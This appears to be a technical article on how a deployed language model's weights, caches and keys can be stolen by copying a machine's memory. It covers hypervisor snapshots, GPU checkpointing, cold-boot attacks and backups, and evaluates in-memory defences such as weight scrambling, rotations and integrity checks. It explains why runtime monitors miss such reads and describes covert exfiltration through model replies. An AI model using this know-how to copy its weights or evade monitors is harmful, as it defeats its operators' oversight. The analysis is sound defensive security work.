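# Cold-snapshot extraction of a deployed model's state, and the limits of in-memory defences

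## What a running model consists of and what a cold snapshot copies

A cold snapshot is a copy of everything a computer holds at a given moment (main memory, disks and the memory of its accelerator chips). Someone takes the copy from beneath or outside the running software and examines it later on separate equipment. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term, and engineers and forensic investigators know parts of the subject as checkpointing, memory acquisition or cold-boot attacks. Cold snapshots matter for AI security because a deployed language model is physically a large body of data in a machine's memory. Anyone with a full copy of that data and suitable hardware can run, study or retrain the model without its owner.

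In a hypothetical case, a company runs a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented server. It encrypts the disk and runs a monitoring program that checks for strange logins and unusually large outgoing transfers and can shut the model down. An intruder who has obtained an administrator's password for the software layer beneath the server orders a copy of the whole machine. The copy goes to storage the program can't monitor, and some weeks later the intruder opens it on their own hardware. The copy contains the monitoring program, but only as inert data. It very likely also contains the disk's encryption key, because the server needed that key in memory to read its own files.

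### The parts of model state

Model state means everything a deployed model needs or holds while it runs: weights, working data, stored agent memory, code and keys. The parts differ greatly in size and sit in different places.

| Part | Where it sits during operation | Size for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Accelerator memory, with the original file on disk | 140 GB at 2 bytes each |
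| Key-value cache | Accelerator memory, with overflow in main memory and on disk | 1.3 GB for a request of 4K tokens, 42.9 GB for one of 128K |
| Activations | Accelerator memory and on-chip registers | Depends on the workload |
| Agent memory | Disk, or a database on another machine | Depends on use |
| Code | Main memory and disk | Small beside the weights |
| Credentials and decryption keys | Main memory | 16 bytes for a 128-bit key |

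Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Their total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Operators often store weights less precisely to save space. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that shrinks from 14 GB to 3.5 GB at half a byte per weight. The same change would shrink the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB, which would also leave a thief less data to copy.

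A single accelerator (a graphics processor, or GPU, or a similar chip) has between 40 and 192 GB of its own memory, according to figures collected in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026). Operators therefore commonly spread 140 GB of weights over two or more accelerators, and a copy of one accelerator's memory contains only part of the model. To generate each token (a word or word fragment), a GPU must stream all 140 GB through its registers, the tiny stores beside the arithmetic units, as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) points out. The registers hold only a small part of the model at any instant, so a copy of them alone would be of little use.

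The key-value cache is the other large item. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the server stores a pair of vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and it keeps them in accelerator memory for speed, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues give the size for one request as

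2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of the model's attention mechanism), D the count of numbers per head, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 covers the pair. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and 128 numbers per head, which at 2 bytes makes 327,680 bytes per token. A request of 131,072 tokens (128K) then takes 42.9 GB, the figure that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists for this model. One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens approach a terabyte, several times the size of the weights.

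An attacker who copies the cache gets a record of what users were discussing at that moment, in a form that lets the model continue those conversations. Servers once freed the cache when a request ended, but many now keep it so that later requests with the same opening text can reuse it. *LMCache* (2025), which describes a software layer for managing such caches, found in usage data volunteered by users that a growing portion of the cache no longer fits in GPU memory. The overflow goes to main memory or other storage, where more of the routes described below can reach it.

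Activations are the intermediate results of each layer. Each step of the computation overwrites them, but an attacker who has the weights and the text can recompute them.

The remaining parts are small but can still be important. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, usually keeps notes and records of past sessions in files or a database. It also needs credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, for the services it uses. If the operator encrypts the weights on disk, the server must hold the decryption key for as long as it reads them. That key may be only 16 bytes long, but anyone who copies both it and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights.

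Two other ways of stealing a model can resemble a cold snapshot but work differently. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries through the ordinary interface and trains an imitation on the answers. The imitation approximates the model's behaviour but contains none of its keys or its users' data, and the queries appear in the operator's logs. Malware inside the server can read memory directly, but it has to run throughout the theft on a machine whose defences are active. With a cold snapshot, the attacker searches for keys and weights entirely on their own equipment, with no time limit.

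### Four routes to a copy

The invented case used a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. A hypervisor can save a virtual machine's disk and memory to files, a routine feature for maintenance and recovery. An attacker needs an administrator's account to use it. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a malware report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes intruders in VMware systems who could use the management console to steal cloned snapshots of virtual machines and extract credentials from them. Broadcom's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor to vSphere*, a notice from VMware's owner, attributes the intrusions to compromised administrator credentials and denies that a product flaw was the cause, though it also mentions vulnerabilities "associated with Brickstorm" that earlier releases had patched. The intruders in CISA's report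 were after passwords, so the campaign is a precedent for the route but not evidence that anyone has taken a large model this way.

Process checkpointing works one level higher, on a single program or group of programs. The most widely used tool on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which saves a running program to files from which it can later resume. Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers (packaged programs isolated from their neighbours), has built on CRIU since 2022. The Kubernetes (2022) announcement describes how operators can copy a running container without notifying the software inside, then restore and analyse the copy in a separate environment as often as they like. The feature was designed for defence, and its design document, *KEP-2008*, describes an investigator looking into unusual activity in a container. According to CRIU's *Kubernetes* page,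 the feature has since moved from alpha to beta, and a checkpoint includes process memory, open files and network sockets.

For a long time, snapshots of a running program left out the accelerator, where most of a model sits. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension that saves processor and GPU state in one snapshot. Its purpose is reliability, since a job that can resume from a saved state loses less work each time it is interrupted. The paper cites a training run of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The extension blocks new calls to the GPU, waits for pending work to finish, and suspends the program on the main processor. It then has the GPU's driver move accelerator memory into main memory, and saves everything together. The program needs no modification.

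On an Nvidia H100, a training job for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that occupied 54 GB of GPU memory took 77 seconds to save and 39 to restore. GPU memory made up more than 80% of each language-model snapshot, and often more than 90%. At the same rate, 140 GB would take a little over three minutes to save, although Stoyanov and colleagues tested nothing of that size and storage speed matters a good deal. CRIU has included the extension since version 4.0, and Modal and MemVerge use the mechanism in production, so copying processor and accelerator state together is an ordinary operations task.

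The tool's limits would also apply to an attacker. It needs elevated privileges on the host, it covered only a single machine at the time of the study, and it pauses the job during the copy. Users may notice when an inference server stops answering for over a minute. Process checkpointing is also the least external of the routes, because the tool runs on the same operating system as the model.

Physical access gives an attacker another way to copy the model's state. Main memory stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and because the charge leaks, the machine refreshes it every few milliseconds. In 2008, *Lest We Remember*, by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, showed that data remain in memory after the power is cut for far longer than most specialists had assumed. At normal operating temperature, the test machines took from about 2.5 to 35 seconds to lose everything. Chips cooled to about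 −50 °C still had 99.9% of their bits correct after a minute without power. One module kept in liquid nitrogen had errors in 0.17% of its bits after an hour.

An imperfect copy was also enough. Programs often keep values derived from an encryption key next to the key itself, and the team used this redundancy to reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a common cipher, within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed. They unlocked disks protected by several popular encryption products, and recovered a user's login password and the private keys of web servers. The attack required brief physical access to the machine but no account on it.

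The timings are out of date, since they come from machines made between 1999 and 2007, and the newer ones already lost their memory contents faster. Servers with error-correcting memory generally cleared it on start-up, though the team noted that an attacker could move the chips to a machine that does not. Present-day models are also harder to copy this way because a large accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is built into the same package as the chip and cannot be removed from a socket. This method therefore captures only main memory, with its credentials, keys and any overflow from the key-value cache. An attacker who also has the machine's disk needs only the disk's encryption key from memory to read it.

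The last route is through the backup system, which copies disks on a schedule. A thief who gets into the backup store obtains those copies without touching the server. *Towards Designing A Secure Plausibly Deniable System for Mobile Devices* (Chen, 2020) makes this point about phones and personal computers, whose cloud backups amount to a regular series of disk snapshots. A disk backup is only a partial cold snapshot because it lacks the contents of memory, but it can still include the weights file and the agent's stored notes. If the operator also archives saved virtual machines with their memory, the backup is a complete cold snapshot.

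### When a copy is consistent

Copying takes time, and a running machine goes on changing its memory meanwhile. A copy that picks up one region early and another late may record a combination of contents that never existed. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, set out when a copy counts as sound in this respect. They treat a snapshot s as a function that gives, for each memory region r, a value s(r).v and the time s(r).t of its copying, and they compare three conditions:

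- Instantaneous consistency: s(r).t = s(r′).t for every pair of regions r and r′, so that all the copying happens at one point in time.
- Quasi-instantaneous consistency: the times may differ, but some instantaneous snapshot would have contained exactly the same values.
- Causal consistency, an older and more permissive notion: if the snapshot includes an effect, it includes the cause.

Suppose a tool reads region A, and a program then changes A and then B before the tool reads B. The copy contains the old A and the new B. Memory never held that combination, so the copy is not quasi-instantaneous. It is still causally consistent unless the change to B depended on the change to A.

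Pausing a virtual machine and copying its memory gives an instantaneous snapshot. A hypervisor can also take a quasi-instantaneous snapshot without a pause, using copy-on-write. It makes every page of memory read-only, and when the running system tries to change a page, the hypervisor copies the old contents before allowing the change. The finished copy matches memory as it stood at the start. CRIUgpu keeps its copy consistent by locking both processors before copying. Software that reads a live machine's memory without any such measure generally does not guarantee even causal consistency, according to Ottmann and colleagues. A common result is page smearing, in which the index of memory pages no longer matches the pages themselves and an analyst may attribute data to the wrong program. They cite earlier work that found page smearing common on busy systems and on those with more than 8 GB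 of memory, a category that includes every inference server.

How much a smeared copy hinders an attacker depends on which part of the model's state they want. Weights do not normally change while a model answers requests, so even a slow, smeared copy can capture every weight correctly, provided the attacker can work out which page belongs where. A decryption key also tends to stay the same while in use. The key-value cache is more fragile. Serving software cuts it into blocks and keeps a table that maps each token position to a block, so a copy with an outdated table may splice one user's conversation into another's. Consistency would also matter for the weights if a defence kept rewriting them, as moving-target transformation does by repeatedly changing their stored form while leaving the model's outputs the same.

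### One copy and many copies

Chen distinguishes a single-snapshot adversary, who accesses a device once, from a multi-snapshot adversary, who accesses it repeatedly. The distinction comes from work on deniable encryption, where a person under pressure wants to give up one password and conceal that a second exists. In the usual design, the whole disk starts out full of random data, a public volume spans it, and a hidden volume sits near the end. Encrypted data looks random, so a single copy does not reveal the hidden volume. But an inspector with two copies from different dates can compare them, and changes to the random-looking bytes in supposedly empty space reveal it.

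On an inference server, the same comparison would separate data that stays the same between copies, mostly weights and code, from data that changes, mostly conversations, agent notes and new keys. A series of copies also captures material that a single copy misses, such as a file that an agent wrote on Tuesday and deleted on Wednesday. Regularly replacing encryption keys protects data written after a single theft, but an attacker who returns after each replacement gets the new key too. Return visits can also require less copying than the first. Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, show checkpoints that start with a full snapshot, followed by incremental ones that save only the changed pages.

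### Defences inside the machine and beneath it

An in-memory defence runs on the same machine, and in the same memory, as the model it protects. The most familiar kind is the runtime monitor, such as the watching program in the invented case. This software watches a running system for signs of attack and raises an alarm or reacts, for instance by ending a suspicious program or erasing a key.

Memory encryption keeps data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the processor. Anyone who copies the contents of the memory chips, however they do it, gets ciphertext and must look elsewhere for the key.

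A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator and operating system. Most server designs encrypt memory and restrict which software may read which pages, so an administrator's hypervisor password is no longer enough to read a customer's data.

Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The owner of a secret checks this statement before sending the secret to the machine. Often a key release service, a separate system that holds decryption keys, does the check and sends keys only to machines that pass. If the company in the invented case had used such a service, its server would not have had the disk key until it passed the check. The key would then have been in the server's memory, and its safety would have depended on whether that memory was encrypted.

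## The case for protecting weights inside the running system

Memory encryption and trusted execution environments are built into particular processors, so an operator whose machines lack them cannot add them later. A software defence inside the server is easier to adopt because operators can add it to the machines they already rent, usually with little effect on the speed of the model's answers. In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put the delay added by hardware isolation at roughly 10 to 20% and say that most operators run their models without it. They also point out that when a model is spread over many machines, a single machine without hardware isolation breaks the protection for all of them.

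The argument also depends on which attackers an operator is likely to face. An operator who rents space in a shared data centre may be more likely to face a curious neighbour, or an intruder with partial access, than someone who can copy an entire machine. If so, a low-overhead defence against these weaker attackers is worth having even though stronger attackers could defeat it. This is a plausible judgement, but none of the studies below measured which attackers operators face. The BRICKSTORM intruders, who had administrator access to the virtualisation layer, would count among the stronger ones.

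### Scattering the weights in memory

Someone who copies the raw contents of a GPU's memory gets unlabelled bytes. To turn them into a working model, they must find where each layer's matrices begin and how the matrices fit together. This is fairly easy on an ordinary server, because PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and vLLM, a popular serving program that uses it, place weights in large continuous blocks and load the layers in order. For a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues found that 91% of the address ranges they checked corresponded to adjacent physical pages of memory. Their program, CloakLM, removes this regularity.

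They consider attackers in three positions, all outside the server that runs the model:

- Another machine in the data centre, or another customer's virtual machine, reaches the GPU's memory through the management network or over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU. An earlier attack called TunnelS used a modified driver to copy GPU memory over this link while it was idle.
- Another customer's GPU sits on the same high-speed network of accelerators and reads its neighbour's memory directly.
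- Someone with physical access puts a recording device on the PCIe link. An earlier attack called Hermes rebuilt neural networks from such recordings.

An attacker in any of these positions gets raw bytes but no record of which address holds which matrix.

Before loading the weights, CloakLM picks a random order for the layers. It sends them to the GPU in that order, at shuffled addresses, so someone recording the link cannot assume that the first data to arrive belong to the first layer. One such shuffle is enough, because the full set of weights crosses the link only at start-up.

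CloakLM then scatters the weights within GPU memory. A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which a system table translates into physical pages, here 2 MB each. CloakLM changes the table so that neighbouring pieces of a matrix may sit far apart on the chips, although the program still finds them at the addresses it expects. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of ranges with adjacent pages fell from 91% to 2.4%. Operators can repeat the reshuffling while the model runs to hinder someone who watches for a long time.

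CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with harmless traffic. The link is mostly idle while a model answers requests, and TunnelS depends on that spare capacity. With the extra traffic, an attacker needed more than eight minutes to copy 48 GB, up from about 45 seconds.

The overhead is small. The program adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM, and the team tested it on Nvidia L40S cards with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The harmless traffic lengthened loading by 9 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. Each reshuffle of the physical pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The time per step of an answer did not measurably change, and overall performance stayed stable with one reshuffle every 1,500 steps. More frequent reshuffling slowed the service in proportion.

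To measure CloakLM's effect on theft, Jain and colleagues copied GPU memory with the TunnelS technique and tried to rebuild the model. Their simulated attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check guesses against. The attacker joined adjacent pages into segments, then tried the segments in different orders until the output matched. On an unprotected server, the attacker recovered models of up to 11 GB, equal to 16 Llama layers, in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, the attacker could not recover even a 64 MB model in the same time.

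The test of the PCIe attack was more limited. The team had no recording device, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the traffic that a device would have captured. Their target was a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Shuffling the layers reduced the rebuilt copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

CloakLM defeats two published attacks, at least as the team ran them. A more inventive attacker might do better. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! ways (about 2.6 × 10³⁵), far too many to try. But each page still holds about a million weights in their original order, which is 256 complete rows if the matrix has rows of 4,096 numbers. An attacker could look for statistical differences between layers, sort the pages by layer, and then reassemble one layer at a time. Jain and colleagues did not test this kind of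 attacker. Their stated aim is to make rebuilding the model take more effort than training an equivalent one, and a search that fails after eight hours is weak evidence that CloakLM achieves this.

For cold snapshots, the scheme's most important limit is stated in its own threat model. It assumes that nobody has compromised the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the GPU drivers or the serving software, and anyone who can read the address mappings can defeat it. The GPU needs those mappings to find the weights, so they must exist somewhere in the machine, and a copy of the whole machine includes them. A thief with a process checkpoint would not have to look for the mappings, because the restored program finds its weights at the usual addresses.

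*EIM-TRNG* (Zhou, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this weakness by keeping the information needed to undo the scrambling on the processor chip. It uses RowHammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Some cells flip every time and others unpredictably. The scheme hammers the rows on either side of a page of weights, stores the weights in altered form, and derives a 256-bit key from the unpredictable cells. The key goes into a small on-chip memory, so a thief who copied only the main memory chips would not have it.

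The team applied the scheme to two small ten-class image classifiers. After 50 swaps between original and altered rows in one model and 80 in the other, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level. Retraining a stolen copy on 1% of the training data worked no better than starting from random weights. These results are encouraging, but the setting is narrow. In their hardware tests, the researchers switched off memory refresh and one form of error correction, which a production server would normally keep on. They also used ordinary main memory, whereas a large language model's weights sit mostly in GPU memory.

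### Changing the weights while the model runs

Unlike CloakLM, which moves pages around, a moving-target transformation changes the matrices themselves. It relies on weight-space symmetry, the fact that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

A network with two layers is enough to show this. Its first layer, W₁, turns an input x into the values of three hidden units. A function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the second layer, W₂, combines the results into one output:

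y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

Let the rows of W₁ be (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−1, 1), one for each hidden unit, and let W₂ be (2, −1, 5). For the input (2, 1), the hidden units have the values 4, 5 and −1, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The output is 2×4 − 1×5 + 5×0 = 3.

If we move the third hidden unit to the front, the rows of W₁ become (−1, 1), (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the entries of W₂, reordered the same way, become (5, 2, −1). The hidden values are now 0, 4 and 5, and the output is 5×0 + 2×4 − 1×5 = 3, as before.

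The same holds for any number of units. If P is the matrix that carries out the reordering, the new weights are PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ. ReLU treats each unit separately, so reordering before it or after it makes no difference, and PᵀP is the identity matrix. Therefore

W₂Pᵀ · ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP · ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! equivalent orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits, and the defender can switch between them as often as they like.

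Suppose a thief copies the first layer before a reordering and the second layer after it. The hidden values are 4, 5 and 0, and the second layer is (5, 2, −1). Both copies are accurate, but their orders don't match, so the output is 30 instead of 3. A thief who copies both layers at the same moment gets 3 whether that moment is before or after the reordering, and doesn't need to know that any reordering took place.

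A single consistent snapshot contains a working model, however often the defender has changed the weights, because the server was using exactly those weights to answer requests. Changing the weights can spoil only a copy that mixes weights from before and after a change, and a hypervisor can avoid making such a copy.

Moving-target transformations are aimed at a different thief, one who has to remove the weights slowly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe an intruder who has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. To avoid notice, the intruder hides the data in the model's ordinary replies to fake user accounts. The number of days this takes is

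T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits sent to each user per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the paper estimates M = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 0.1. A user who reads ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits. At the highest of these values and without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size first would cut this to 188 days. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so compression raises the chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%. If each user also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. These are rough estimates, and the fixed chance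 of detection is a particular simplification, since a busier intruder would presumably be easier to notice.

The paper is mainly about how far a thief can compress a model. Operators who compress a model need it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can accept a compressed file that takes a lot of computation to repair. The compression method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then repeats this up to four times on the remaining error. After the theft, the thief expands the file and trains the model further to restore its abilities.

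The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that scores 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained on a billion more tokens, it scored 54.9%. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer to 14. At 0.58 bits per parameter, it scored 48.4%. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so the compressed file had preserved most of the model's general knowledge.

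A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though the team gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not run the compressed model. The evidence for compression of 10 to 15 times is therefore fairly good for one small model, and higher figures are more speculative.

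Compression weakens a moving-target defence because a shorter theft spans fewer changes. It doesn't remove the obstacle entirely, since a server that changed its weights every hour would still do so nearly 90 times during a four-day theft. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for a way to undo the changes themselves. The defence they tested, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had proposed in 2023, uses rotations instead of reorderings. In a model's attention mechanism, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K affect the result only through the product W_QᵀW_K. The defender picks an invertible matrix O and replaces the pair with

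W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀW_Q and W_K′ = OW_K.

The two O terms cancel in the product, so the model behaves as before even though the numbers in both matrices have changed.

The intruder can exploit that unchanged product by computing it on the server at any time and applying singular value decomposition, a standard method of splitting a matrix into simpler factors. The factors stay the same after every rotation, so they provide a common set of coordinates for pieces taken at different times. This aligns the pieces only partly, because each matrix still depends in part on the rotation in force when the intruder read it. A short period of training is needed to correct the remaining mismatch.

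The team tried this on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They aligned the layer, inserted it into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the rotations that connect the two. A few tens of training steps were enough to recover useful weights. Relearning all the layers of the full model together proved much harder. They suggest working through the model one layer at a time, but did not demonstrate a complete recovery.

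They conclude that the defence is not enough on its own. Adding irregular noise to the weights raised the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly 50% and reduced MMLU performance by 6%, but they expect that a skilled attacker could filter out the noise. On this evidence, rotations would delay someone stealing the weights slowly by an uncertain amount, but would not delay someone who has a complete snapshot.

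Two other defences in the paper also alter the weights. Training a model to be less compressible made compression only 3 to 10% harder. A forensic watermark worked better. The defender makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode when and where that copy of the model was in use, which takes about a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 once the data are loaded. The 128-bit message remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, though nobody in the study tried to remove it deliberately. The watermark can't prevent theft, but any snapshot of the weights includes it. If the stolen model later turned up, its owner could tell which server it came from.

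### Checking that the weights have not changed

Runtime integrity checks address sabotage and are among the defences with the lowest overhead. An attacker who can flip a few well-chosen bits in memory, for instance with RowHammer, can ruin a neural network. In one case, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, proposed an early defence that computes a short checksum for each group of weights. It adds up the weights in the group, with some of their signs reversed according to a secret key, and keeps two bits of the sum M:

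⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

The most damaging attacks flip the top bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes the sum by 128 and therefore the second check bit. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which the first check bit detects, but two flips in opposite directions can cancel out. To make this less likely, the scheme builds each group from weights far apart in memory, and the secret key makes it hard for an attacker to choose a pair that will cancel.

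The server recomputes the checksums whenever it loads weights for a calculation and compares them with the correct ones stored on the processor chip. If a group's checksum doesn't match, the server sets every weight in that group to zero. RADAR detected about 96% of flipped bits in ResNet-18. After an attack that had cut accuracy to 0.18%, zeroing the affected groups restored it to 61–66%, depending on group size. With large groups, the checks added less than 2% to the running time on a simulated processor and needed 5.6 KB of storage.

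*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim but monitors the model's behaviour instead of its weights. It adds small counters to an accelerator to record statistics about each layer's activations, such as how many are close to zero. A compact classifier on the chip compares these statistics with a stored profile of normal operation and raises an alarm when they differ. The system detected up to 98% of attacks on image models and between 74% and 95% of those on language models.

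Repair was much less successful for language models. After 100 flipped bits, a Llama model with a billion parameters fell from 67.3% accuracy to 22%, and the system brought it back only to 27%. The monitoring adds about 10% to the time for each answer, or about 6% with fewer counters. It also needs new circuits in the accelerator, so operators can't add it to servers they already have. The team emulated the counters in software to test detection and estimated the hardware overhead with chip-design tools, so the system's performance on a real chip is still unknown.

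Both systems detect changes to weights but not reads. Copying memory doesn't change the weights, so RADAR's checksums still match and BARE-AI's counters record normal activity. Neither system was designed to prevent theft, and both teams assume that the attacker already knows the weights and uses them to choose which bits to flip. Operators have good reason to run these checks against sabotage, but the checks don't protect against a cold snapshot.

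### What each defence assumes about the attacker

| Defence | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CloakLM | Raw GPU memory or a recording of PCIe traffic | The address mappings, and control of the host, hypervisor or drivers |
| EIM-TRNG | The contents and location of the memory pages that hold the weights | The key in on-chip memory |
| Moving-target transformation | Unencrypted weights on a live server | Enough bandwidth to remove them before the next change |
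| RADAR and BARE-AI | The weights, and a way to flip bits in main memory | Access to the checksums or monitor on the chip |

A hypervisor snapshot that includes the GPU gives an attacker the address mappings and all the weights from the same moment, without requiring extra bandwidth. CloakLM and moving-target transformations both fail in that case. EIM-TRNG has a better chance against someone who removes chilled memory chips from a server, because its key is not on those chips.

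These defences protect the weights that the server has loaded into memory, but not the original weights file on disk. An intruder who finds an unencrypted copy of that file in a backup can load it on another machine with none of the defences running.

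## Why a snapshot passes a monitor inside the machine

A hypervisor snapshot defeats CloakLM and moving-target transformations for a reason that applies to any defence made only of software and data on the copied machine. Let S be everything the snapshot contains, and let R be any secret or device that the running system relies on but the snapshot lacks. R might be a key inside the processor, or a second server that has to approve each request. The argument then has five steps:

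1. A runtime monitor can react only to events it can observe, such as a login, a new process, a changed file or an unexpected delay.
2. A read from beneath the operating system produces no such event. Memory has the same contents afterwards, and the same programs go on running. The monitor's chance of raising an alarm is therefore the same with or without the snapshot.
3. If R is empty, S alone determines how the system responds to any input. A copy of S on suitable hardware can compute whatever the original could.
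4. The attacker controls the copy and can leave the monitor switched off.
5. A defence against cold snapshots therefore needs a non-empty R or a sensor outside the machine.

In the hypothetical case of the rented server, the intruder used only the hypervisor's login and its connection to storage, so the monitor's records for that day would look like those of any other day. If the monitor gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, there is a 1% chance of an alarm on the day of the theft, but it would be a coincidence and not evidence of a theft. Making the monitor more sensitive would only produce more false alarms.

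Step 3 can be written as y = f(S, R, x), where x is an input and y is the system's response. When R is empty, this becomes y = f(S, x), and the attacker has S. If the system uses random numbers, the copy gives the same responses with the same probabilities. The argument also covers stored credentials. A copied access token works for the attacker until the operator revokes it, and the operator has no particular reason to revoke it if they haven't noticed the copying.

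R must be non-empty, but that is not always enough. The model must also be unable to run without R, and the attacker must be unable to obtain or use R with what is in S. Suppose a remote service sends the decryption key to anyone with the right password, and the server keeps that password on its disk. The key is in R, but an attacker who copies the password can get it. R also has to stay outside the machine's readable memory. Once a server fetches a key and stores it in ordinary memory, the key is part of S.

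### Self-erasing weights and hidden keys

A server might overwrite its weights whenever it detects a debugger, an unexpected restart or a change to its own code. The erasing code has to run to do this, and nothing runs in a snapshot saved to a file. The attacker can therefore search the file for weights without triggering the erasure. If they run a copy and it erases itself, they can start again from the saved file. They can also find the erasing code and remove it.

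Erasure can still stop an intruder if the monitor detects them before the copy is complete. A sealed physical module that held the decryption key and wiped it when someone opened the case could do more, because the key and the sensor would both be in R.

A developer might also hide the key inside the program, either by encrypting the weights and scattering pieces of the key through the code, or by computing the key from the code itself. But the program has to assemble the key without outside help, and the copy contains the same pieces and instructions, so an attacker can run the copy up to the point of decryption and read the result. Often the attacker doesn't need to do this, because the decrypted weights were already in memory when the attacker made the copy. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) reports finding decrypted weights in memory on a small device whose software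 offered built-in model encryption. The software had to decrypt the model before loading it, so the encryption did not protect the weights in memory.

Step 3 concerns what the copy can compute, whether or not the attacker understands how it works. Very strong obfuscation might hide the key and even the weights from someone who studies the program, but the copied model would still answer prompts. Computing directly on encrypted data is different, because the user keeps the key needed to read the results, and that key is in R. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) considered this approach for small security programs but rejected it because the methods of the time supported few operations, had far too much overhead, or both.

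### Query counters and rollback

A program that checks a four-digit PIN might lock itself after three wrong guesses. An attacker with a saved copy can make three guesses, restore the copy, and make three more. Trying all 10,000 possible PINs takes at most 3,333 restorations. The same method defeats a daily limit on a model's answers, or a licence that expires after a million requests, if the count is part of S.

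Restoring an earlier saved state is called rollback, and it undoes whatever the system has erased or counted since. Encrypting and signing the saved state doesn't prevent rollback because, as Parno and colleagues point out, the old state is consistent and genuine, merely out of date. Their examples include undoing a user's password change.

*The Forking Way* (2024) models a program that starts in state s₀ and uses a function f to compute each new state from the current state and an input, so the first input gives s₁ = f(s₀, i₁). The program saves s₁ to disk. An attacker stops the program, restarts it and supplies s₀ instead. The next input then gives f(s₀, i₂), a state with no record of i₁, even if i₁ was a wrong guess.

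The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which can only go up, stored where a restoration doesn't affect it. The program increases the counter at every change and writes the new value into its saved state. When it starts, it compares the two values and rejects the saved state if its value is lower than the counter. Restoring S changes the value in the saved state but not the counter, because the counter is in R.

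If the power fails after a plain counter has gone up but before the program has saved its new state, every saved state is behind the counter, and the program permanently refuses to start. The program cannot tell this crash from a rollback, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes. The program could let the operator repeat the last request after a crash, but an attacker could then fake a crash and enter a different guess.

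Memoir solves this by keeping a summary of all past requests instead of a count. It uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge. After request number n, the fingerprint is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where rₙ is the request and hₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint. The latest fingerprint goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. After a crash, the newest saved state may still contain hₙ₋₁. Memoir will continue from it only with a request that turns hₙ₋₁ into the hₙ stored in the chip, and only the original request does so. Memoir also requires the program to be deterministic, so repeating the request gives the same answer and the attacker learns nothing new.

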